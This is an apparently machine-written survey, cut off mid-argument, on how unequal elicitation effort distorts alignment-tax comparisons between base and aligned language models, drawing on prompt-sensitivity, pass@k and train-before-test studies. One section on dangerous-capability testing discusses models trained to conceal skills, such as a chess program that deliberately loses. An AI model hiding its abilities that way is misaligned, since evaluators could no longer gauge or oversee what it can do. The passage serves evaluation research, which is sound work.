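# Unequal elicitation effort in comparisons of base and aligned models

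## What an alignment tax estimate compares, and how effort enters it

An alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developers train it to be helpful, honest or harmless. Pretraining first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because the text could plausibly be an exam paper. Further training on instructions, human preferences or safety data produces an aligned model, the kind that people use through a chatbot. To estimate the tax, researchers test the model before and after this further training and subtract the later score from the earlier one, so a positive result is a loss. If the aligned model scores higher, the result is negative and is called an alignment bonus.

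A test score also depends on how the model is tested. The tester chooses the wording of the question, the length of answer to allow and the rule for marking it, and these choices can change a score by more than the alignment training did. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and it includes prompting, sampling, tools and light fine-tuning. Elicitation effort is the amount of that work, measured in staff hours, prompts tried, attempts, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or computation. If the base model gets less elicitation effort than the aligned model, or a kind that doesn't suit it, the difference between their scores mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the testing.

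### The difference formula

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI developer Anthropic, gave an early statement of the idea in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Their main alignment method was a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They also trained some models to behave as if that prompt were always present. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of small models, which is an alignment tax, but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they found a small tax at every size.

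That paper already shows the measurement problem. Cleaning up the odd spacing and punctuation in the Lambada passages changed accuracy much more than the alignment prompt did. Askell and colleagues ran the coding tests at sampling settings they describe as not optimized. When they added the alignment prompt, they also recast each task as a dialogue in which the assistant introduces its code by saying that it has tested the function and knows it to be correct. That statement may account for part of the large models' bonus.

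The same subtraction is still standard. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D),

where Φ is a performance metric, D is a set of general tests, θ_pre stands for the parameters of the pretrained model and θ_safe for the parameters after safety training. Nothing in the formula stands for the prompt, the sampling settings or the number of attempts. There is also a gap between the definition and the experiments, which begin from the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Such a model is better called a starting model than a base model, and a tax measured from it leaves out whatever the earlier training cost.

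*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same difference for the reasoning ability of models before and after safety training, but sets negative values to zero and calls the result the safety tax, so a bonus cannot appear. Averaging this quantity over many noisy tests will also tend to produce a small tax where none exists, because negative errors are set to zero and positive ones are kept.

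### What moves a score

The prompt is often the largest influence. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Alibaba base models on the 500 competition problems in MATH500, using four prompt formats. Two of the formats were templates that wrapped fixed text around every question.

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template written for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |
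| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The larger model's accuracy ranges from 0% to 69% with no change in its parameters. These base models are unusual, however. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would explain why prompting with the question alone works so well.

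Adding worked examples to a zero-shot prompt, which has none, makes it a few-shot prompt. The examples show the model that an answer should follow the question and what form it should take. Showing the form can matter a lot when a program marks the answer and looks for it in a particular place.

Chain-of-thought prompting is instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, so that it can use them to reach that answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues credit it with substantial improvements in mathematics and coding. An aligned model may well write out its steps without being asked, in which case the instruction helps less.

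Higher temperatures make a model's choice of each token more random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models on three mathematics tests and found that accuracy changed by up to 15%. All nine models had been trained for reasoning, rather than given a fresh round of preference or safety training. Temperature does not always have this effect. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports similar results at temperatures of 0.6 and 1, but changing the template significantly altered the scores of a 32-billion-parameter base model.

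The token limit is the maximum length of a response. An answer that reaches it stops partway and is normally marked wrong, so a tight limit penalises whichever model writes more. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reasoning models are extremely sensitive to this limit.

Repeated attempts change what the score measures. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance on every problem, they score 40% and 30% with one attempt. With five independent attempts, the first still scores 40%, but the second scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning led its starting model by 6.1 points at one attempt on AMC'23, a set of 40 problems. At five attempts, it trailed by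 1.8 points. That is less than one problem, so it's safer to say that the lead disappeared than that it reversed.

### The shortfall decomposition

All of this fits into one piece of notation. Write a score as S(model, settings), where the settings include the prompt, the sampling, the token limit, the number of attempts and the marking rule. For a stated set of permitted settings, each model has a ceiling, the highest score it can reach within that set. Its elicitation shortfall is the ceiling minus the score it actually got. The measured tax is then

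S(base, settings used) − S(aligned, settings used)
= (base ceiling − base shortfall) − (aligned ceiling − aligned shortfall)
= ceiling tax + aligned shortfall − base shortfall,

where the ceiling tax is the base model's ceiling minus the aligned model's.

Suppose the base model could reach 70 and the aligned model 68. The ceiling tax is 2, a small real loss. Now suppose the tester uses a plain chat-style question, which leaves the base model 15 points short of its ceiling and the aligned model only 3 points short. The measured scores are 55 and 65. The measured tax is therefore 2 + 3 − 15 = −10, which the tester reports as an alignment bonus of 10, even though the marking and the reported scores are correct.

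As long as the settings used belong to the permitted set, neither shortfall can be negative. Under-eliciting the base model therefore lowers the measured tax, and under-eliciting the aligned model raises it. The two errors cancel only when they are the same number of points. In practice, testers observe only the best score they have found so far, not the ceiling itself, and a better prompt may later raise that score.

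Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 82.9 on MATH500 for the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compared with the base scores in the table above, this gives a bonus of about 14 points if the base model gets the bare question and about 83 if it gets the template that suits it worst. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different sampling settings and token limits, and the instruction-trained version also had more mathematics training, but the 69-point spread comes from the base model's prompt alone.

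The error can also make the trained model look worse than it is. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One test task was to extract a company's ticker, a section number and a date from text in the style of a financial filing. Partway through training, accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%. Most of the apparent errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8% once the marking allowed for this, so the strict marking rule had created a shortfall of 37 points. More forgiving marking does not remove every tax. On another of Yuan's tasks, sorting requests into five categories, the model finished training 30 points below its starting score even under the more forgiving marking.

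### Why identical settings are not equal elicitation

Running both models with the same prompt, temperature and token limit removes one source of error, but it does not make the shortfalls equal. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an extreme case in which prompts in chat format made the base version of a small Qwen3 model produce gibberish, because it had never learned what the format's special markers mean. A tester who gave both versions prompts in that format would have learned very little about the base model.

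A prompt written for base models can instead put aligned models at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on stories in which a character holds a mistaken belief, and asked all of them to complete a sentence. Because this might have been unfair to the instruction-trained models, a follow-up gave 21 of them a question in their own chat format. Their average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, so the completion format had put them at a small disadvantage. The best of them did not improve, and the highest score overall came from the completion format.

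Some researchers adapt the prompt to the type of model. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), base models get a statement to complete and instruction-trained models get a direct question. This seems like an improvement, but a model's native format is not reliably its best, so finding the better format requires testing both. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-trained models did best with their own chat template plus a prompt written for mathematics. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), however, applying the native template lowered accuracy for all six models tested on 200 mathematics questions with one worked example, usually by a substantial amount.

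Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models using both native and identical formats. The models predicted what people chose in bargaining, persuasion and other games played over several rounds, a task quite unlike the usual capability tests. With each model in its native format, base models won 9.7 comparisons for every one they lost. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with identical plain prompts and 5.3 to 1 with identical chat templates. Base models won more often than they lost in every format, which is good evidence that their advantage comes from the models themselves, but the ratio fell by almost half when both models had the same format. Shapira and colleagues also tried rewording the prompts, and they excluded some formats from the analysis because base models put too little probability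 on any of the permitted answers. That filter is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the settings in which the base model's shortfall would have been largest.

### What reasoning research can contribute

Much of the controlled evidence about shortfalls comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code. RLVR is not alignment training in the usual sense, because it aims at capability and its reward comes from a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict what people prefer. Liu and colleagues point out that training on a learned reward usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the reward model is accurate only near it, and that RLVR can do without this penalty.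 The boundary between RLVR and alignment training is not perfectly sharp, since the safety training in *SAVeR²* uses RLVR methods with a language model grading the safety of each response.

RLVR studies are relevant to the alignment tax because they calculate the same difference with the sign reversed, subtracting the score before training from the score after. If the starting model's score is too low, the gain is inflated, just as an alignment bonus would be. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RLVR papers and found that most gave the starting model a much lower score than its developer or an independent evaluation had. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when properly tested, outscored the trained model.

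One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 for the same starting model under better settings, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points if those settings didn't also help the trained model. But they might have raised both scores equally, leaving the gain unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the starting model's reported score was at least 15 points below what it could reach, but finding the true gain would require testing both models under the same range of settings.

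The same mechanism applies in alignment research. Training can teach a model to handle a test's format, and this will look like new ability in a before-and-after comparison. The size of the effect may differ, because preference and safety training change other things, including how readily a model refuses, and often start from a model that already handles chat formats well.

The decomposition leaves open which settings the subtraction should use. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for what models lose in later training, separates what a model can do "if prompted ideally" from what it does by default, and either could be worth comparing. On one view, testers should run each model as its ordinary users would, which gives the default-use tax. On another, they should compare the best performance each model can reach within a stated set of methods, which gives the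 ceiling tax. On a third, they should spend the same stated amount of elicitation effort on both models, which gives the equal-effort tax.

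## The view that default use should be compared

People worry about an alignment tax because, if alignment training makes a model worse at their work, they have a reason to choose a less aligned model, and developers have a reason to skimp on the training. Both pressures depend on the performance people see when they use the model, which is the case for measuring the tax in default use. A skill that appears only after a week of prompt writing doesn't help someone who types one question, and losing it won't make that person switch to a competitor. Defenders of this view can accept that more prompting effort would improve performance and still deny that the alignment tax should include the loss of that improvement.

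The argument for comparing default use assumes that most users do little elicitation of their own and that they would notice if a model got worse. The evidence for the first assumption is much better.

### How people use chat models

For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of US adults to look up an assigned topic, such as vaccines or highway repair, with ChatGPT. They then searched the conversations for eight prompting strategies. Only 6.2% of the 4,154 prompts contained one. Nine people asked for step-by-step reasoning, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and three gave an example, as in few-shot prompting. Of the 747 people whose conversations were analysed, 24% tried at least one strategy. The paper's main figure of 19.1% is a share of all 937 people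 recruited. The data come from November 2024. Rates may be higher for other tasks, because people looking up information have little reason to supply worked examples.

People also stop experimenting early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 chats from 2023 and 2024. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of request, about two in every three sessions, but within roughly five sessions the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. Different users settled on different phrasings, with no sign of converging on a best one. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did lead them to experiment again.

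These habits also change over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the share leaving the model to infer the requested action, rather than stating it, rose by 14.9 percentage points. This shift probably favours aligned models, since a base model is more likely to continue a vague request than to act on it.

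The tasks matter as much as the phrasing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) classified 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing made up three-quarters of them, and about 70% of use was unrelated to work. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines OpenAI's newer data, which cover a million consumer messages a month. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of requests in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. If alignment training lowered a model's score by 10 points on those tasks and had no effect on others, the default-use tax would average less than half a point across the September 2026 requests.

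That calculation depends heavily on whose use is counted. OpenAI's sample leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked 35% of Claude.ai conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, and with that weight the same 10-point loss becomes a tax of 3.5 points. The two companies sort conversations differently, but that difference is probably too small to explain the gap. Use also differs by country. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, all paid online workers. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, but translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan. A default-use tax therefore always applies to a particular group of users, which the tester has to name.

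Some users do put in more effort. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after controls for the task, the model and the country. They may have learned to prompt better, but people who got poor results may also have left before reaching six months, and Claude judged which conversations succeeded. In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), users refined earlier work in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations and told Claude how to interact with them in only 30%. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so refinement must be less common in use as a whole. Even so, a test that marks only the first answer leaves out the refinement that many users do.

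The assumption that people would notice a loss is weaker. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of people in the United States. Only 19% of the political conversations contained any reaction to an answer, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. A tester could find a model noticeably worse on politics before many of these users did. Defenders can reply that a wrong answer harms people whether or not they spot it. That harm is a good reason to measure default use, but it doesn't support the claim about adoption.

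### Accessibility profiles

If each user has a few habitual phrasings, and these differ between users, no single wording of a test question represents default use. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores models across many wordings. It tests no pairs of base and aligned models, so its results are relevant to measuring a default-use tax but don't show how large the tax is.

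For a question q, they define accessibility as the probability that the model succeeds on a wording f drawn from the reasonable ways of asking it:

A_q = Pr(the answer to f is correct), with f drawn from D_q,

where D_q is the distribution of wordings. The system prompt, tools, sampling and marking stay fixed. In practice, the estimate is the fraction of the tested wordings that the model gets right.

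Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from six tests. They kept a rewording only if other language models judged that it had the same meaning as the original, and human annotators agreed with this filter on 97–98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. The median number of wordings per question was 7 to 10, depending on the test, and 18 to 21 models answered all of them.

The latent share is the fraction of questions that a model solves under at least one wording. The reliable share is the fraction that it solves under all of them. The ordinary benchmark score has to lie between the two, because the original wording is one of those tested. These are the medians across models, in percent:

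| Test | Reliable share | Benchmark score | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5 | 49.3 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 46.1 | 70.6 | 87.2 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 58.2 | 74.2 | 84.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 68.9 | 84.0 | 93.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 |

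Two further measures cover a fixed number k of independently drawn wordings. Access@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them do:

Access@k = E_q[1 − (1 − A_q)^k]

Reliable@k = E_q[(A_q)^k]

where E_q is the average over questions. At k = 1 both equal the mean accessibility. As k grows, Access@k rises towards the latent share and Reliable@k falls towards the reliable share.

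An invented example shows how the tax can depend on the measure. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of the questions, but each only under half of the wordings, while the aligned model solves 40% of the questions under every wording and the rest under none. Both have a mean accessibility of 40%, so the tax on that measure is zero. On Access@5, the base model scores 77.5% and the aligned model 40%, a tax of 37.5 points. On Reliable@5, the base model scores 2.5% and the aligned model 40%, a bonus of 37.5 points.

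Real models differ less than this, but the same reversal is common among models with similar mean accessibility. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose means differed by at most 2 points. In 62 of these pairs (53%), the model that scored higher on Access@5 scored lower on Reliable@5. In the largest reversal, on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, though their means were within 0.1 points of each other.

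Choosing pairs that are nearly tied makes reversals likely, so the 53% is less alarming than it sounds. Access@2 plus Reliable@2 always equals twice the mean accessibility, so if two models have exactly the same mean, a lead on one measure at k = 2 is an equal deficit on the other. Both gaps were larger than 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. Large differences between models mostly hold under either measure, but an alignment tax of a point or two could easily change sign.

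Faghih and colleagues also compared rewording a question with repeating it, in a smaller experiment with four models on three of the tests. They drew five answers to each of seven wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within one wording. A tester who samples one prompt repeatedly will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the model is for people who word the question differently.

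The most literal score for default use is the mean accessibility, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wording works the first time. The reliable share is stricter and comes close to what defenders of this view care about. Users phrase questions in their habitual way and don't know whether another wording would work better, and the reliable share counts only answers that don't depend on finding the right words. It suits cases where nobody checks the answer, as with most of the political conversations in the Rutgers panel. Access@k better describes someone who runs code, sees it fail and asks again. Faghih and colleagues make the same distinction between failures that are easy to detect and failures that may go unnoticed.

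The reliable share has practical limits. It can only fall as testers add wordings, so both models need the same set. The rewordings came from a language model and all count equally, whereas real users favour some phrasings and write others that a careful paraphraser would not produce. Using two wordings need not take more model calls than one ordinary run, because testers can use half of the questions. On the four larger tests, this was enough to estimate the two-wording versions of both shares to within 5 points for every model, but it often wasn't on TruthfulQA and MATH-500, which had fewer questions.

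### The missing default of a base model

A base model has no ordinary chat users, so the tester has to decide what counts as its default prompt, which could be the bare question, a chat template or a few worked examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this choice changed the score by up to 69 points. Without such users, there is no data on user behaviour to show which score to use in the comparison. Averaging over rewordings of the question doesn't help, since the template around the question stays fixed.

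One reply is that a base model is hard to use, so a large alignment bonus is the correct result. OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of its early instruction-following models on prompts from its customers fits this view. But the reply only establishes that alignment training makes a model a better product. It doesn't establish whether the training also damaged something, because the gain in usability may be large enough to hide the damage.

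Defenders could also prompt the base model the way its actual users would. These users are mostly researchers and developers, who would probably include worked examples. This choice is reasonable, but it gives the base model an expert's prompt and the aligned model a casual one, so the comparison is no longer of ordinary use on both sides.

A better reply is to compare two chatbots that differ in how much safety training they received. People almost always choose between chatbots, not between a chatbot and a raw base model, and a developer who wants to save on alignment would still train the model to follow instructions and cut back on the safety training. Both versions would then have a natural default, and the default-use tax would be the difference between them. The experiments by Sun and colleagues that start from Instruct models are already close to this. The reply works well for safety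 training, but a default-use tax for the whole path from base model to aligned model means little unless the tester states the base model's prompt next to it.

### Defaults that the vendor can change

The aligned model does have a default, but its vendor chose it. The vendor writes the system prompt, which is instructions placed before the user's message, and sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Changing either one can change the default-use tax without retraining the model.

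Such a change can be large. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that operators can switch on or off, and Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes both ways. Switching it on raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 39.5% to 54.0%. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the reliable share by 10.9 points. If a vendor switched thinking on when it released a new round of safety training, a tester who compared the two products would attribute all of these differences to the training.

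Users also don't always stay with the default. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), about 79% of sessions with a travel platform's assistant used its reasoning mode, which is on unless the user turns it off. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both ChatGPT and a chatbot run by their university. Of these, 78.4% knew that the university's chatbot let them switch models, and 41.4% had done so. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose its stronger Opus models instead of the default, Sonnet, for 51% of their use, so a test at the default setting would cover less than half of that use.

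Defenders can answer that default use means typical use, and that testers should weight the settings by how often people choose them. They can add that the vendor's choices are part of what people get. If a vendor cuts reasoning effort to save money and the answers get worse, users are as badly off as if bad training had made them worse. Both points are fair, as long as the result is treated as a fact about a product on a certain date. To measure how much a training method reduces performance, testers should hold the product settings fixed across both models and repeat the test under more than one set of them, because the result may change with the next system prompt.

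### Lost skill and lost convenience

After alignment training, a model asked for a Python function might first ask what the function is for, then write it correctly once the user replies. A tester who marks only the first response records a failure, as if the model had lost the ability to program. The answers in Yuan's experiment that left out the word "Item" are a real example. A default-use tax combines losses from changed behavior with losses of ability without distinguishing them.

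The defenders' reply is that the user pays either way. An extra exchange costs time, an answer in the wrong form can break a program that reads it, and convenience is a large part of why people prefer one chatbot to another. This is right about the user's loss, but the developer also needs to know what to do about it. A line in the system prompt may fix the form of an answer. Restoring a lost skill takes more training, or a different alignment method. (Whether a search for better prompts recovers more for base models than for aligned ones is a separate question.)

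Accessibility profiles can partly distinguish abilities that training made harder to elicit from abilities it removed. If the reliable share falls after training but the latent share holds, the model can still answer most of the questions, but users have to phrase them the right way. If the latent share falls too, training more likely removed some of the model's ability to answer. Qwen3's thinking mode shows the first, milder pattern on MMLU, where the latent share rose from 86.3% to 89.5% while the reliable share dropped.

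However, a high latent share on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a skill survived, because a model can get answers right by luck. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed independently on each of seven wordings would get at least one right 87% of the time. A high latent share is stronger evidence on tests such as MATH-500, where a lucky guess is unlikely. Even there, the latent share covers only rewordings of the question under fixed settings, so a skill that needs worked examples or a longer token limit to appear would still look lost.

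## The view that best achievable performance should be compared

The main argument for the ceiling tax, which compares the base and aligned models at their best, is that alignment training did not destroy a skill if a few worked examples bring it back. Saying that training destroyed a skill is a claim about what the model can do. A failure under one prompt can't establish that, because a different prompt might have worked.

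Risk evaluators have their own reason to look for the best achievable performance. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack won't stop at the first refusal or bad answer. They may try hundreds of prompts, connect the model to tools or, if the developer has released the parameters, fine-tune it. An evaluator who tried only ordinary questions would underestimate what this person could get. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees that evaluators should use the best scaffolding they have (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). His overall sense, though, is that the problem is not that bad.

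Strictly, the risk argument supports measuring the aligned model's best achievable performance, not comparing it with the base model's. For a skill such as designing weapons, a large drop from the base model to the aligned model would be good news, because it would suggest that training had removed the skill and not just taught the model to refuse.

### Performance and competence

The case for comparing best achievable performance relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics and psychology. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. For example, an English speaker who once says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

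Psychologists have used the distinction to find hidden abilities and to gather evidence that others are missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor hand control hides it. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never start speaking, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

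Testers would have evidence that alignment training destroyed a skill only if the model still failed after they removed obstacles unrelated to the skill, as in the chimpanzee experiment. In Firestone's example from machine vision, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Failure after that much training is far better evidence that a skill is missing than failure on one prompt.

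Firestone's view of fair testing also supports giving base and aligned models different prompts. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give rodents water or cocaine, children stickers and adults money. Giving them all dollars would treat them equally but would not test the same thing in each group.

Firestone compared people with machines. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence in a way that applies more easily to two versions of one model, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They cite experiments by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned the higher probability, because the question also required an ability to make explicit judgements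 about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to base models. A base model may fail a test about mistaken beliefs because it can't answer in the required format, yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A tester who accepts those probabilities as answers will find that the base model's best achievable performance is higher, even though few chatbot users ever see them.

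### Testing base models for hidden skills

Safety researchers have debated whether tests for dangerous capabilities should cover the base model as well as the aligned one. The worry is that training on feedback can teach a model to stop showing a skill without removing it. For example, trainers might reward a chess program for making them work hard to win and punish it whenever it beats them. A simple test would rate it much lower than the base model, because it would usually find a way to lose. But it would still need much of its chess knowledge to give players of every level a good game.

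Supporters of base-model testing add that some skills may show up better when a model continues a text. Most chess in the pretraining data is written as lists of moves, so a model may play better when continuing such a list than in a conversation about chess.

The sceptics' main reply is that the chess example doesn't resemble what developers do. Developers want models to be good at software engineering and at working independently, so they reward these skills. Refusals and half-hearted answers are a more realistic concern for bioweapons and cybercrime, but the sceptics expect a little fine-tuning to remove them. They also expect base models to do badly on long open-ended tasks even after a lot of prompting, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did get poor results from the base version of GPT-4. If so, a base model's low score is weak evidence about what the aligned model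 could do.

The sceptics would instead test a helpful-only model, which the developer trains to do every task as well as possible but not to refuse. It should be as capable of long tasks as the aligned model, without the refusals. But somebody has to create a model that will help with anything, and one participant in the debate was uneasy about training it at all.

The reply is convincing for skills that developers reward. For skills that they discourage, both sides accept that the aligned model's ordinary answers are not enough, and they disagree mainly about which other model to test. But safety training could improve a skill while also teaching the model to hide it. The chess program, for example, might become stronger than the base model and still lose every game. Testing the base model or the helpful-only model would not detect this improvement, so testers would have to elicit the skill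 from the aligned model itself.

### Train-before-test

One way to elicit skills from every model is to fine-tune them all on the same task data before scoring them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes this method because developers increasingly use what they know about popular tests when they choose training data. Unlike training on the test questions, this is not cheating, but it leaves some models better prepared than others. Fine-tuning every model on the same data adjusts for that difference.

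Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained for five passes through up to 50,000 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tried three learning rates, and they trained the instruction-tuned models both with and without a chat template. They used separate validation questions to choose among these options, then scored the best version on the test questions.

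The main result concerns how well the benchmarks agree about which models are better. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which gives the last column here:

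| How the models were tested | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no examples | 0.52 | 76% |
| Directly, with five worked examples | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| After equal task training | 0.76 | 88% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that direct scores reflect both a model's potential and its preparation, and that equal training removes much of the effect of preparation. In support of this, base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the final rankings are probably not just a product of the fine-tuning.

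However, much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones on every benchmark. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. A base model and its aligned version are the same size, so the one that does better on one benchmark may do worse on another, even after equal training.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 base models along with their instruction-tuned versions, though they did not set out to measure an alignment tax. The tuned versions are ordinary chat models, so the evidence bears on alignment training more directly than most reasoning research does. On Natural Questions Open, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd under direct testing and its instruction-tuned version ranked 24th. After equal training, they ranked 3rd and 4th. Across all 24 pairs, the median gap on this test fell from 10.5 places to 3. Models whose scores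 are too close to separate can swap places in the published ranking, so a difference of a place or two means little, but the gap narrowed by much more than that.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models on the single factor that best explains their trained scores on all 24 benchmarks. In this ranking, 13 of the 24 pairs are in adjacent places, and the base model is ahead in 17. This suggests that the ceiling tax is usually small and more often positive than negative. Gemma-7B is a clear exception to the small gaps, ranking 16 places above its instruction-tuned version. The evidence for the tax's sign is weak, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 16 if the pairs were independent. The ranks also don't show how many points separate the models.

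According to Zhang's (2026) later account of the work, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, direct testing shows which model works best immediately, while train-before-test shows which adapts best to new data. The second ranking is of little use to someone who plans to use a chatbot without further training.

### How the permitted methods define the ceiling

Equal training can narrow a gap either by revealing a skill that one model already had or by teaching it that skill. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show how hard it can be to tell which has happened. They studied models trained for mathematical reasoning, not preference or safety training. Before testing, they gave each model a short course of reinforcement learning. The model first practised on one question with a known answer. It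 then practised on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

In previously published scores, the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by 27 points on average. After the course, that lead almost disappeared. On MATH500, a base model from the Llama family rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the version trained for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. But a comparison of best achievable performance should use each model's best available score, and the trained model's best was its published 50.0%. If the settings were comparable, the gap between the best scores is 9.5 points.

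Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task, not from better reasoning. That may be right, but they gave the base model reinforcement learning on mathematics, and many of the other models had already received much the same training, so it is not surprising that their results were close. Models that had learned from the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 still kept their lead.

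With enough fine-tuning, every difference would disappear. Let M be the set of permitted methods and C(model) a model's ceiling under them. If M includes the alignment training itself, a tester can turn the base model into the aligned model and continue from there, so

C(base) ≥ C(aligned).

If M also includes enough retraining to turn the aligned model back into the base model, then

C(aligned) ≥ C(base).

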